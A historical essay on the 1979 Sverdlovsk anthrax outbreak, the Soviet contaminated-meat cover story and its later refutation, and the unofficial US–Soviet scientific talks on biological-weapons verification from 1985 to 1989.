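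The American explanation did not easily account for patients falling ill over about six weeks. Specialists believed at the time that inhalation anthrax appeared within two to six days of exposure, so a single cloud of spores in early April should not have produced new cases in mid-May. American analysts therefore supposed that the early victims had breathed in the spores and the later ones had eaten meat from animals infected by the same cloud.

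The CIA asked Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. He noticed that the analysts had no sign of the intestinal cases their theory required, which made him doubt their sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. An American exchange scientist who had been working in Sverdlovsk that April reported nothing unusual. That was weak evidence, because the scientist arrived after the outbreak began, and even on the worst day only about ten patients went to hospital in a city of more than a million. But Meselson had good reason to be cautious, since the same agencies were making the "yellow rain" accusation, which he helped to discredit.

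### The doctors' account in Moscow

Meselson had been trying for years to question the Soviet doctors. He recounts in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) that he asked the secretary general of Pugwash in June 1986 to renew his request, and that the message reached a Soviet ambassador in Geneva on 7 July. The Soviet embassy in Washington telephoned with an invitation on 23 August. Four days later he was in Moscow, at Soviet expense, talking to four people who had worked on the outbreak: Burgasov, Nikiforov, Nikiforov's assistant Olga Yampolskaya and the epidemiologist Ivan Bezdenezhnykh.

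They told him that the wet summer of 1978 had caused a fodder shortage, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement that contained ground slaughterhouse waste. A plant at Aramil, about 15 kilometres from the city centre, broke the rules for sterilising it. One contaminated batch of 29 tons went on sale on 25 March 1979 and sold out within days. The first animal fell ill on 29 March. Owners slaughtered sick sheep and cows without the required veterinary approval and sold the meat illegally, mostly in the south of the city. They said that 96 people caught anthrax and 64 died, all of them from the intestinal form.

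This story explained why most patients lived in the south and why so many of them worked at one ceramics factory, which had received 15 cattle carcasses on 8 April and sold the meat. The doctors said laboratory tests had found the same strain in the feed, the meat and the patients. They gave Meselson a health ministry report dated May 1979 and original leaflets warning against privately sold meat. Nikiforov showed him 14 colour autopsy photographs with severe bleeding in the intestines, and said the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case.

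Meselson described all this to American diplomats before he left. The U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (1986) reports that he had no way of knowing whether the story was true, but that it seemed coherent and, if false, was "well-rehearsed". He did not think the doctors were following a script. They said they had orders to give him everything he wanted, but when he asked how he might visit the suspected site, Burgasov replied that it was outside his jurisdiction.

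The timing struck the embassy's diplomats. On 21 August, two days before the invitation, the United States had formally complained about Soviet violations of the BWC, and the treaty's members were about to hold a review conference. The diplomats wondered whether the Soviet government was trying "to put the Sverdlovsk albatross to rest".

### Nikiforov's lecture and the questions

In October 1986 Lederberg's group from the US National Academy of Sciences came to Moscow for a meeting on biological weapons. According to the academy's minutes, Nikiforov arrived without his slides, and everyone agreed to wait while someone fetched them. He then lectured to both delegations for two hours and showed pictures from the autopsies.

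The Americans asked for more time, and the next day they questioned Nikiforov and Yampolskaya for another two hours. Lynn Rusten, a member of CISAC's staff, wrote down the answers in *Special Session with Dr. V.N. Nikiforov and Dr. Olga Yampolskaya* (Rusten, 1986). Both doctors talked freely about the patients, and Nikiforov was adamant that he had not seen one soldier or policeman in the hospital. But on almost everything that could have tested the meat story, he referred the Americans to sources they could not reach. He said the data on how the disease spread had been collected by Bezdenezhnykh, who had died the month before. He had not kept the strain himself, but said a special institute might have kept it.

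Some answers did not match what Meselson had heard in August. The doctors had told him then that no household had more than one case. Nikiforov now thought that perhaps ten families had had more than one, which fit the meat story better because families eat together. In August he had also said that the lungs were undamaged in every case. When an American now asked whether it surprised him that a patient with severe bleeding in the brain had healthy lungs, he answered that these lungs had been partly affected and had bled a little. Either change could have been an honest slip of memory after seven years. The Americans could not easily press him because they had not yet received Meselson's written notes.

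Lederberg also handed Nikiforov a *New York Times* article from July 1980 that printed the émigrés' version, with a map showing Kashino, 18 miles southeast of the city, where there had supposedly been more cases. Neither doctor had heard of the place. To illustrate how rumours spread, the Soviet co-chairman, Evgeny Sverdlov, then told a story about a woman who fled Kiev after the Chernobyl accident and refused to believe blood tests showing that she was well. Nikiforov added that during a cholera epidemic he had heard his own death announced on the radio. Kashino was a real village, and it later turned out that sheep there had tested positive for anthrax in April 1979.

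### Lederberg's advice

On 12 October, Lederberg wrote that he had "very little doubt" that the two doctors had been describing their own experience of an epidemic of intestinal anthrax. He thought their story was consistent and did not conflict sharply with the other evidence, and he judged that it would be "extremely imprudent" for the United States to keep citing the epidemic as a violation of the treaty. If the disease had come from food, he argued, the accusation would discredit the United States with other countries and persuade the Soviet side that the Americans cared more about propaganda than about verification.

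In the same memo, Lederberg was much less trusting about Compound 19. He called the epidemic a secondary issue. His primary question was what the military site did, which the doctors had not addressed. He pointed out that sick soldiers would probably not have gone to a civilian hospital, so Nikiforov could have told the truth about his ward and still missed part of the outbreak. Lederberg wrote that the United States had "every reason to demand satisfaction" about suspected sites, and he suggested testing the Soviet government's new openness by asking what form of inspection it would accept. If Washington also wanted to investigate the epidemic, he recommended going to Sverdlovsk to talk to local medical staff, survivors and the families of the dead.

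Eleven days later Lederberg was more confident that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. In *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979 and Soviet Compliance* (Lederberg, 1986), he called the Soviet account "very likely to be true" and most of the émigrés' testimony hearsay. He again said that secret military work was the central question, and that dropping the epidemic from the list of accusations would not ease American concern about that work.

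His proposal was attractive because, if the meat story was true, the United States could drop a bad argument without losing a good one. But the epidemic was the best-known reason for suspecting Compound 19, and a government that stopped citing it would have found it harder to demand an inspection there.

### The American tour of 1988

Meselson, too, distinguished between plausibility and truth, at least in private. In January 1988 he told diplomats that the Soviet explanation was completely plausible but that whether it was completely truthful was another matter, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *Discussions on 1979 Sverdlovsk "Anthrax" Incident and Current Status of Chemical Weapons* (1988). He again asked to see the military institute in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviet Union had by then declared under the BWC. A colonel who worked on arms control said that any visit would have to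 be reciprocal.

That April, Meselson brought Soviet doctors to Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, to present their account to American specialists. Major General David Einsel, an American intelligence officer, wrote a sceptical memo about the first meeting, *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988). He accepted that the story was plausible. But two-thirds of the patients were men, nearly all were adults, and the doctors again said that no household had more than one case. Einsel thought this fitted an accident affecting people at work far better than a batch of meat that people took home to their families.

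Anyone at the meetings could have made this argument, since it used only the Soviet doctors' own figures. The scientists in Meselson's group later wrote that they had come away thinking the Soviet explanation plausible but in need of more evidence about the autopsies and the spread of the disease. Meselson went further in public, testifying to a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation rather than an explosion at a weapons site.

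### Why the account was convincing

Much of what the doctors said was true, and on some details the Soviet account was more accurate than the American government's. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, livestock had died that spring, and the leaflets were authentic. The doctors' figure of 64 deaths was very close to the number investigators later established, whereas the émigrés had spoken of a thousand. Nikiforov was also right about the soldiers. The CIA had believed that the army handled the outbreak almost alone, but the later investigation found that military personnel took little or no part in the medical response.

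Some of the witnesses were probably sincere. Yampolskaya, who had worked on the intensive care ward, said she knew nothing about how the disease had spread until she heard Bezdenezhnykh explain it to Meselson in August 1986. She later co-authored two papers proving that the disease came through the air, which she would be unlikely to do if she had knowingly lied in 1986. Burgasov had run the response and must have known more. According to The National Interest's *The Story of the Deadly Anthrax Outbreak*, he continued to dispute the cause after the Russian president had admitted it. How much Nikiforov knew is unclear. A doctor in his position could have accepted the official story because it matched the part of the epidemic he saw.

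The autopsy pictures were real too, but they proved less than they seemed to. Nikiforov told Lederberg that once anthrax has spread through the body, it causes bleeding in every organ, however it entered. Bleeding intestines were therefore compatible with inhalation. One set of pictures showed damage on the tongue and stomach, where he believed the bacteria had entered. This was better evidence that the victims had eaten contaminated meat, but he had chosen the pictures, and nobody outside could see the rest. Meselson's notes from August also mention black, dead lymph nodes around the lungs. Seven years later, damage between the lungs helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

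The Americans also heard the same account several times. Nikiforov and Yampolskaya had briefed Meselson in August, and Lederberg thought Meselson's telephone call to the health ministry had led Nikiforov to prepare for the October meeting. A Soviet official had given a similar report to the review conference in September. The versions agreed because they came from the same small group, and the Americans could not see the records or visit the places that might have contradicted them.

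### How investigators found the cause

From 1990, Soviet newspapers and magazines printed interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who questioned the meat story. On 27 May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, told a newspaper that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). This was part of a wider admission about the Soviet programme. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, so he was well placed to know, but he also had a reason to blame others. He gave no details, and within months the head of his own disarmament committee said he doubted that the infection had come from the military site.

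Local pathologists had better evidence. Faina Abramova had come out of retirement to carry out autopsies during the outbreak, and she and her colleague Lev Grinberg still had notes on 42 of them and preserved tissue. Slides of the tissue showed damage between the lungs that is characteristic of inhalation anthrax. They published their findings in 1993, including in a paper they wrote with Yampolskaya.

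Meselson finally reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 with a team that included his wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, and returned in August 1993. The victims should all have been downwind of the source at the same time if the spores had spread through the air, or have been buyers of contaminated meat if the spores had come in food. To tell which, the team needed to know where each victim had been in early April 1979, but the KGB had taken the records.

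In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) explain how they replaced the missing records. They obtained a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and lists from hospitals. Guillemin directed interviews with the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their families, to find out where the patients had worked and what they had done before falling ill. Meselson had worried that people would turn the interviewers away, but he said in Brickley's profile, *Matthew Meselson*, that "everybody gave them tea and cake."

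The team removed three people whose tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, which left 66 deaths and 11 survivors. They knew the home and workplace of 66 of these 77 patients, and mapped where each had probably been in the daytime during the week of 2 April. They placed 57 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip, and three more had jobs, such as driving a truck, that might have taken them there.

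The team worked out the date of the release from weather records and the movements of five men. The men lived and worked in other parts of the city or beyond it, but had attended classes for military reservists at Compound 32, an army base next to Compound 19. The classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the men went home each evening. The first human cases appeared on 4 April. Records from the city's airport, which the team obtained from an archive in Colorado, showed that in that time the wind blew along the strip only on the Monday. During the rest of the month, fewer than 2 per cent of the readings showed a wind from that direction.

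Livestock also died of anthrax in six villages, including Kashino, all along the same line as the human cases and up to 50 kilometres from the compound. The earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, three days after the north wind. Some papers mentioned a sheep that its owner had to slaughter on 28 March and another that died on 3 April. An anthrax case before 2 April would have supported the meat story, but the team found no record of a diagnosis for either animal. Even if one had been ill, illegal meat sales could hardly explain why the human cases lay along a line that matched one day's wind.

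The study also explained why the outbreak lasted so long. Experiments with monkeys had shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks before causing disease. If everyone had inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before symptoms was nine or ten days, and the longest among those who died was 43 days. Inhaled spores could therefore account for the later cases, which American analysts had attributed to infected meat.

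### Whether the scientists were fooled

The intelligence agencies had been right about the cause of the outbreak since March 1980, though they had less evidence than Lederberg and Meselson thought they needed. If Washington had taken Lederberg's advice, it would have dropped a true accusation because two doctors had made a good impression. Meselson's tour and testimony also made the false account more respectable than Soviet officials could have made it themselves.

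The damage was limited because American intelligence never accepted the tainted meat story, and because Lederberg and Meselson were aware of the gaps in their evidence. Lederberg wanted an inspection and had suggested interviewing survivors and families. Guillemin later found out where the victims had been largely through such interviews. Meselson asked to see the site during his first visit and was still asking two years later.

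Their defenders can also say, correctly, that scientists settled the case, but access mattered much more than conversation. Meselson accepted the doctors' story as plausible in Moscow, then rejected it once he could visit families and count graves. He could do so only because the Soviet state had collapsed and its successor let him in. Earlier contacts did help once he was there. Yampolskaya joined his team, and even Burgasov gave it documents on the livestock deaths. Meselson still emphasised the need to investigate on the spot in Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* (2025).

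Yeltsin had already blamed the military by the time the investigators arrived, but they provided evidence that did not depend on anyone's word. In 1998 a Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, said in an interview reproduced by Wampler and Blanton that nobody at the base where the accident supposedly took place had fallen ill. However, the government's list of the dead included five people who lived at the base, Compound 19.

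The map could not show what the compound had been doing with anthrax. Officials there said they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the amount released could have been as little as a few milligrams or nearly a gram, so an accident in lawful defensive research remained possible. American weapons specialists thought this estimate was absurdly low and believed pounds had escaped. Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said the compound had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale and the accident happened because staff failed to replace a filter. His account answered the question that Lederberg had called primary, but outsiders could not check it at the site. According to PBS, Western inspectors had still not been inside.

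## What American and Soviet scientists told each other, 1985 to 1989

Nikiforov's two-hour lecture on the Sverdlovsk outbreak was part of a series of talks that lasted more than four years. Lederberg discussed biological weapons with the Soviet side at a regular CISAC meeting in Moscow in June 1985, and again in Washington in April 1986. A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists then held four meetings on the subject: in Moscow in October 1986, Washington in May 1988, London in April 1989 and Moscow again in October 1989. According to private minutes that CISAC's staff kept, no Soviet participant ever mentioned the weapons programme.

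### The rules of the meetings

Lederberg opened the London meeting by going over the rules, according to National Academy of Sciences minutes. The delegations did not represent their governments, but they were not supposed to work against them either. Participants spoke and wrote only for themselves. They were not to announce what the group had discussed or try to reach agreed conclusions, though each side could report to its own government. In October 1989 the Soviet delegation proposed writing joint recommendations. The Americans declined because the National Academy of Sciences did not allow its committee to issue joint documents.

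These rules let people try out ideas that their own colleagues disliked, and the Americans did so more than once. But the rules also meant that delegates risked almost nothing by saying something false. A delegate who said in private that everyone was keeping the treaty put nothing on the public record, unlike a government that sent the United Nations a false declaration.

### Washington, April 1986

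Most of CISAC's meeting in Washington was about nuclear weapons. Lederberg argued that biological weapons needed a group of their own, because the two sides had no other forum for sharing information about them. His main technical worry was breakout, a rapid move from lawful research to weapons, which he thought would remain possible whatever either side was doing at the time. He also said that distrust over biology was affecting other arms control talks. According to the National Academy of Sciences minutes, he cited a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had launched an anti-Soviet campaign "based on uncertainties". He almost certainly meant Kucewicz, who had correctly named Ovchinnikov as the head of the programme two years earlier.

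V. I. Ustinov, a Soviet foreign ministry official, said that members at the last review conference had been satisfied with how all countries were carrying out the treaty. By then the United States had been accusing his government over Sverdlovsk for six years, but the minutes record no objection.

The talk then turned to chemical weapons. Paul Doty, an American biochemist, said he had studied how to find undisclosed stockpiles and saw no solution. Lederberg suggested that an agreement that left some room for violation might paradoxically increase confidence, because a side that kept its defences would not be helpless if the other cheated. Roald Sagdeev, the space scientist who led the Soviet delegation, joked that Soviet policy on alcohol also tolerated clandestine use.

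### Moscow, October 1986

The new group first met at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry, whose director, Ovchinnikov, had persuaded the Soviet leadership to expand the weapons programme. He was abroad and sent his regrets. The Americans' partner in the talks was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, which also had representatives on the secret council that supervised the programme, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*.

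The Soviet delegates may not have known about the programme. Most were prominent scientists who had never met as a group before, and they had received their first briefing on the subject of the talks about a week earlier. The virologist S. G. Drozdov, who worked at a polio institute, said he was glad to learn that the treaty existed. Zilinskas thinks that even in the General Staff only a few people knew of the plan to expand the programme when the leadership was considering it. The minutes do not indicate which delegates, if any, knew about the weapons.

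Some of the Soviet participants in the October 1986 meeting were not scientists. Ustinov came from the foreign ministry and O. M. Lisov from the defence ministry. Two unnamed men sat in for Sagdeev, and the Americans were told only that they were experts. Lederberg (1986) noted that Lisov looked dour and "did not utter one word during the entire meeting". The hosts videotaped everything, and when Lynn Rusten of CISAC's staff asked for a copy, officials first told her that videotapes were stringently controlled. Two years earlier, the Soviet scientists who confirmed the programme to a Western colleague had done so outdoors or in noisy crowds. A scientist who wanted to hint at it during this meeting would have had to do so on camera and in front of a defence ministry official.

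The two delegations quickly agreed that biological weapons were extremely dangerous and had no rational military use for a superpower. Y. A. Schvedkov, a political scientist at a Soviet institute for the study of the United States, said the treaty was working and that he did not think anyone was violating it. Several Americans were nearly as confident. Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spoke of a strong feeling that the treaty had been effective. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, called the problem "almost entirely in the future", apart from one past incident that the two sides had begun to clear up. That same year, the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme.

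Lederberg was more careful. He said each side needed to know that the other was complying, and not just that it was complying itself. He also came close to asking the Soviet delegation a direct question when he told them that many of their biotechnology sites were rumoured to have links with weapons. If the rumours were groundless, he argued, the Soviet Union was only harming itself by refusing to discuss them.

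The Soviet scientists replied with invitations. Evgeny Sverdlov, who chaired the Soviet side, said that his institute had spent $5 million, plus a sum in roubles, on a laboratory for dangerous microbes. He promised that it would be completely open and that visitors could question the staff. Drozdov said his polio institute already welcomed foreigners. Both offers may well have been sincere, but they were of little use to someone who suspected weapons work in other buildings. Lederberg later wrote that his remarks on verification had drawn little concrete response.

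Sverdlov also gave the clearest argument at any of the meetings for building trust through personal contact. Suppose, he said, that someone accused Rich of developing biological weapons. Sverdlov could dismiss the charge if he knew Rich and his work well, but otherwise he would have no way to judge it. This is reasonable for Rich's own laboratory. But Sverdlov could not have learned what the US Army was doing in Utah by knowing Rich, nor could an American have learned what was happening in Sverdlovsk by trusting Sverdlov.

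The Soviet scientists most wanted joint research. They suggested working together on vaccines, cancer and the human genome, and A. D. Mirzabekov, a molecular biologist, said that the United States should start by relaxing its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology. The request was understandable, since Soviet biology was short of equipment and contacts, but it included dual-use technology that the secret institutes could have used.

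### The declarations of 1987 and 1988

At the treaty's review conference in September 1986, members agreed to exchange information each year about certain biological laboratories. The Soviet Union sent its first declaration in October 1987 and another in April 1988. The 1987 list included two military institutes for biological defence, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (1988), a cable to the embassy in Moscow. They were the Institute for Military Medicine in Leningrad and an Institute for Microbiology with facilities in Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Aralsk.

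Nikita Smidovich of the Soviet foreign ministry presented these declarations to the academies' meeting in Washington in May 1988. He stressed that his government had gone beyond what the rules required by declaring every laboratory at the second-highest level of containment and listing the publications of its military researchers. He complained that few countries had taken part, that the American report for April 1988 was late, and that the previous one had omitted work done under contract, for example at universities. Both delegations said the exchange of data contributed significantly to understanding each other's activities.

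The Soviet government seems to have been largely honest about where its military sites were. Zilinskas lists the main places where the defence ministry did offensive work in the 1980s as Kirov, Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and the test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island, code-named Aralsk-7. All four appear to match entries in the declaration. But the government lied about their purpose, describing sites that developed, made and tested weapons as centres for defence.

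It also left out the weapons themselves. According to Leitenberg, the government apparently did not start to destroy them until late 1989. The government also did not admit that Biopreparat's institutes had any connection with weapons. Zilinskas places these institutes in Koltsovo, Leningrad, Lyubuchany, Obolensk and Stepnogorsk.

The form that all members used left another gap. It covered research centres and laboratories, but not the plants that the Soviet Union kept ready for wartime production. In October 1989 Lederberg was still suggesting that members add information about factories that produced dangerous microbes.

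The declarations were false, but American diplomats could still question their details. In July 1988 the State Department told its embassy to ask for maps and coordinates, because street addresses were not enough to identify the sites. It particularly wanted to know whether the declared institute in Sverdlovsk was in or near Compound 19. The Soviet government answered in August and corrected its answer in December, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Demarche to Soviets on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)* (1989). The Soviet government also asked for details of every laboratory that had a contract with the Pentagon for biological defence. In May 1989 the Americans proposed to go step by step, starting with an exchange of lists of the scientific papers that each side's declared laboratories had published in 1988.

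### Washington and the US Army's laboratory, May 1988

Lisov came to Washington with Smidovich, and this time he spoke. The two officials proposed that scientists from both countries set up a forum on how to verify the treaty. The Americans liked the idea, as long as the academies ran it and it stayed unofficial.

The Americans brought up two public statements that had damaged trust. One was a remark by Valentin Falin, a Soviet official quoted in the *New York Times*, that his country could respond to American missile defences with biological weapons. Smidovich said people had misunderstood it. The other was the story in the Soviet press that the Pentagon had created AIDS. The U.S. Department of State's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), a report on Soviet propaganda, reproduced a cartoon showing a beaker of the AIDS virus, with a caption about Pentagon specialists. According to the minutes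 of the National Academy of Sciences, the Soviet delegates immediately answered that scientists knew the story was untrue. This answer was honest but revealed no Soviet secret, and Soviet newspaper readers did not hear it because the talks were confidential.

On the second day the group went to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, the main American biodefence laboratory. Three of its researchers gave talks on haemorrhagic fevers and vaccines, and the visitors then saw a high-containment laboratory and an isolation unit on a short tour of part of the building. The visit was the first by a Soviet group of this kind and had been hard to arrange.

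The next day the Soviet delegates asked why security had been so heavy. The Americans replied that the laboratory held dangerous microbes and visitors who wandered about would risk infection. This was true, but people with something to hide could have given the same answer. The two sides then discussed how much even a thorough visit could reveal, and the Americans resolved to think the question through. V. T. Ivanov, who led the Soviet delegation, recognised that his side now owed the Americans a visit and said he would try to arrange one.

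In the July cable, the U.S. Department of State did not oppose the unofficial talks but complained that Moscow was using them to get around official channels. The Soviet government had given American diplomats two and a half pages on the Sverdlovsk outbreak, while its doctors had told American scientists much more. The department asked for information that others could independently substantiate, which the doctors' talks had not provided.

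### London, April 1989

By the London meeting, both sides had brought in people from military laboratories. Thomas Monath, a virologist, came from the US Army institute that the Soviet group had toured. K. Rayevsky headed the infectious diseases department at the defence ministry's Institute for Military Medicine in Leningrad. The other Soviet scientists had met Rayevsky only once before. They kept asking him to explain his ministry's position, and sometimes disagreed with him openly or lost patience with his army point of view.

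Steinbruner proposed two numerical thresholds to define the quantities of microbes that the treaty allows for peaceful purposes. A laboratory that held more than the lower threshold would have to declare and explain its stock. Amounts above the higher threshold would be illegal unless the parties agreed to an exemption. He measured amounts in infectious doses, an infectious dose being the amount that infects half of those exposed, so that a single scale could cover very different microbes.

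| Category of microbe | Declare | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme: usually fatal and spreads easily between people | Any amount | More than 1 billion doses |
| Serious: can kill or disable but spreads poorly | More than 1 trillion doses | More than 1,000 trillion doses |
| Not regulated: too mild for major military use | No amount, but the microbe is listed | No limit |

The figures were averages over 90 days. A new or unlisted microbe would go into the strictest category until the parties agreed to move it. Vaccine makers could exceed the limits if they held ten times as much of the same microbe in killed or weakened form, which would make it very expensive for a weapons maker to pose as a vaccine maker. Inspectors would check the stocks at every listed site, and armed forces could not have aircraft or missiles equipped for spraying. Monath pointed out that armies also sprayed from the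 air to kill insects, and the American delegation was divided on this ban.

The plan was attractive because nobody would have to prove what a stock was for. If inspectors found too much, the owner was in breach, whatever the explanation. Steinbruner knew the plan would not catch everything. He argued in his paper that a system able to find the smallest hidden violation would cost too much and intrude too far, and that demanding one put achievable goals at risk. He also wrote that neither superpower appeared to have given biological weapons a place in its military doctrine, evidently unaware that the Soviet General Staff had a directorate for them.

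The limits would have worked only partly against the actual Soviet programme. They would have made its stocks plainly illegal, but inspectors would have counted only what was in the buildings the Soviet government listed. The limits would also have had little effect on a standby plant, which could be empty on the day of the inspection.

Alexis Shelokov, a vaccine specialist at the Salk Institute, had worked out what would have made the visit to the Army's laboratory more useful. His approach was to collect so much information beforehand that a false account would be hard to keep consistent. A country would first identify which of its laboratories vaccinated their staff against unusual diseases, had had accidental infections in the past five years, or owned large fermentation tanks, walk-in freezers or chambers for testing aerosols. After choosing a site, the visitors would receive:

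- annual reports, publications and a list of current projects, with the microbes used in each;
- the number of staff in each occupation and building, with the education of senior people and the names of visiting scientists;
- a map of the surroundings, a site plan and detailed floor plans.

They would then compare all this with what they saw, and could interview employees at every level. The interviews would have mattered most in a secret Soviet institute, but the scientists there had signed promises of secrecy, and Shelokov's list included nothing to protect employees who talked.

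V. Abarenkov, who had helped negotiate the treaty as a junior Soviet delegate, asked when a country would have to accept an inspection. The Americans had deliberately left that out. Lederberg hoped that states would voluntarily open the laboratories they had already declared, and said the aim was to learn about legal activities, not to pursue alleged violations. This made the idea easier for Moscow to accept, but it gave visitors no right to see sites the host had not declared.

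The discussion of smallpox shows how easily a reassurance could sound like medical common sense. Smallpox no longer existed in nature, but both superpowers still vaccinated their soldiers against it, and Monath said many people suspected the Soviet Union of doing so because it feared an attack. He suggested that the two countries map the virus's genes together and eventually destroy the remaining stocks. Rayevsky answered that soldiers needed the vaccine because they lived in crowded barracks and were the first to respond to disasters such as Chernobyl, and because the disease might return. He added that smallpox was not a practical weapon, since it would spread through the unvaccinated civilian population. Lederberg shared some of the Soviet doctors' medical doubts. In fact, the Soviet programme had developed smallpox as a weapon. Rayevsky may not have known this, but his medical arguments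 would have sounded the same if he had.

### Moscow, October 1989

At the next meeting, again at the Shemyakin Institute, Rayevsky said that Soviet experts had studied Steinbruner's limits and found them too high. He estimated that they would allow a country to keep 500 tons of anthrax. He wanted a separate limit for each microbe. The Soviet side also wanted plague and smallpox in the strictest category. The Americans replied that many ordinary laboratories worked with plague, and that very tight limits would hinder medicine. Both delegations passed the problem to a technical group.

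Rayevsky was right about the anthrax, and the Americans accepted that the plan needed work. Yet his own government's standby plants could have made far more agent than that in wartime. A low limit doesn't constrain a cheating state if nobody can find its stocks, so his strictness was not evidence of good faith, though he may have been giving his honest opinion as a doctor.

Sergei Prozorovsky, who directed a civilian institute of epidemiology, made another, more ambitious Soviet proposal. He suggested that each country's parliament set up a committee to monitor the treaty. Each committee would include two or three members of parliament, representatives of ministries and the scientific academies, and ten to twelve independent scientists. Members would serve four or five years and have permanent visas for the other country. They would check on their own government and inspect the other side.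 The press would cover their work, and the public would report possible violations to them.

The Americans were enthusiastic, and Lederberg said that the political changes in the Soviet Union made such ideas more believable than before. The Americans described how Congress already supervised American biological defence, and left behind the programme's environmental impact statement, which weighed over two kilograms. The plan was the only proposal at these meetings that gave an ordinary citizen somewhere to report a secret. But the new Soviet parliament was only a few months old in October 1989, and for the plan to work, Soviet scientists would have needed legal protection and the committee would have needed the power to open General Staff buildings.

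Rayevsky also brought a list, for discussion only, of what the treaty should allow and forbid. It included a ban on developing biological weapons and a ban on making and testing them in quantities beyond what was needed to assess defences. The wording of the second ban implied that a state could make small numbers of weapons if it said they were for defence, and the Soviet government already described its secret sites that way.

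Ivanov asked about American private companies and American-owned laboratories abroad, which he said were a concern to his government. Lederberg replied that the United States had hundreds of private firms making biological products, and offered to try to answer a more specific question. An honest answer like this could not settle the Soviet suspicion that the Pentagon had moved its weapons work into industry.

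### Four hours in Leningrad

The following day, 7 October 1989, the Americans made the return visit that Ivanov had promised. Their hosts chose Rayevsky's workplace, the Institute for Military Medicine in Leningrad. Its director, Major General Victor Vladimirov, said they were the first foreigners to enter it. A member of the Soviet academy's staff later told them that permission had come at the last minute from General Moiseyev, the Chief of the General Staff. The General Staff also ran the weapons programme through its 15th Directorate.

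Rayevsky was the only member of the Soviet delegation who went along. Lederberg had said he was disappointed by this, because if countries were going to inspect themselves, it was as important for Soviet scientists to see the institute as for Americans. Prozorovsky had been there several times because his institute and this one worked together on vaccines, but D. K. Lvov, who directed the civilian institute of virology, had never been inside.

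Vladimirov told the visitors that his staff did no secret work, and that they studied diseases soldiers might catch and developed treatments, disinfectants and vaccines. The Americans saw the institute's one high-containment laboratory and parts of two others. The largest piece of equipment for growing cultures mentioned in the minutes held a litre and a half. Vladimirov said the institute manufactured nothing and had no fermenters. Lederberg pointed out that a limit of one litre would then be no burden. Rayevsky agreed, and said this was why he could not understand the previous day's discussion of huge amounts of anthrax. The conversation became more relaxed over the course of the visit, which was planned for two hours but lasted four and ended with a meal.

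The American specialists could ask better questions than diplomats would have. Monath pressed Rayevsky on his institute's claim to have isolated Rift Valley fever, an African disease, from a patient in Afghanistan. Both American and Soviet scientists had disputed the claim at a recent conference. Rayevsky could not describe how the virus spread there, because the army had left before anyone could study it. He said his institute was considering having a civilian laboratory examine the virus's genes. This claim could be tested, because there was a sample to examine and there were experts who could judge the result.

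The visitors learned much less about defence against biological attack, the subject that mattered most. Lederberg asked whether the institute worked on it and, if not, whether other institutes did. According to the minutes, Vladimirov answered only the first part. He said that measures against natural diseases would also help against an attack, so his staff could "kill two rabbits with one bullet". Rayevsky refused to share unpublished results from vaccine tests on people until the US Army's laboratory had signed a collaboration agreement.

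Most of what the Americans heard about Vladimirov's institute may have been true. It reported to the army's medical service, and Zilinskas does not list it among the main offensive sites. But his list includes Biopreparat's Institute of Ultra-Pure Biopreparations, in the same city. Its director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected later that month. The visitors could have searched all of Vladimirov's institute without learning anything about Pasechnik's.

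Rusten noticed that the Shemyakin Institute had world-class equipment, most of it from the West, while the military laboratory was comparatively primitive. A suspicious visitor might have concluded that the Soviet military was either neglecting biological defence or doing its better work elsewhere. The declarations had already named several other places an American could have asked to see.

### How much a reassurance is worth

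The many friendly conversations revealed little because a Soviet scientist's assurance was weak evidence that the country was complying. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is cheating, and a Soviet scientist assures her that it is not. Scientists from a country that complies would say this 99 per cent of the time. Scientists from a country that cheats would say it perhaps 95 per cent of the time, because most of them know nothing about the cheating and the rest have orders to lie. The assurance should therefore lower her estimate only to about 49 per cent.

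Because the starting odds are even, Bayes' rule gives the chance of cheating after the assurance as the probability of hearing it from a cheater, divided by the sum of the probabilities of hearing it from a cheater and from a complier. That is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.99), or about 49 per cent. She started at 50 per cent, so she has learned almost nothing, even if she was right to find the scientist honest.

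Suppose she visits a site she chose herself and finds nothing wrong. A complying country might pass such a visit 90 per cent of the time, since even innocent hosts sometimes refuse access or keep poor records, while a cheating country might pass 30 per cent of the time. The chance of cheating then falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. If the hosts choose the site, however, a cheater can pick a clean one. These numbers are invented for illustration.

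| What the American learns | Probability if cheating | Probability if complying | Chance of cheating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scientist gives an assurance | 0.95 | 0.99 | 49% |
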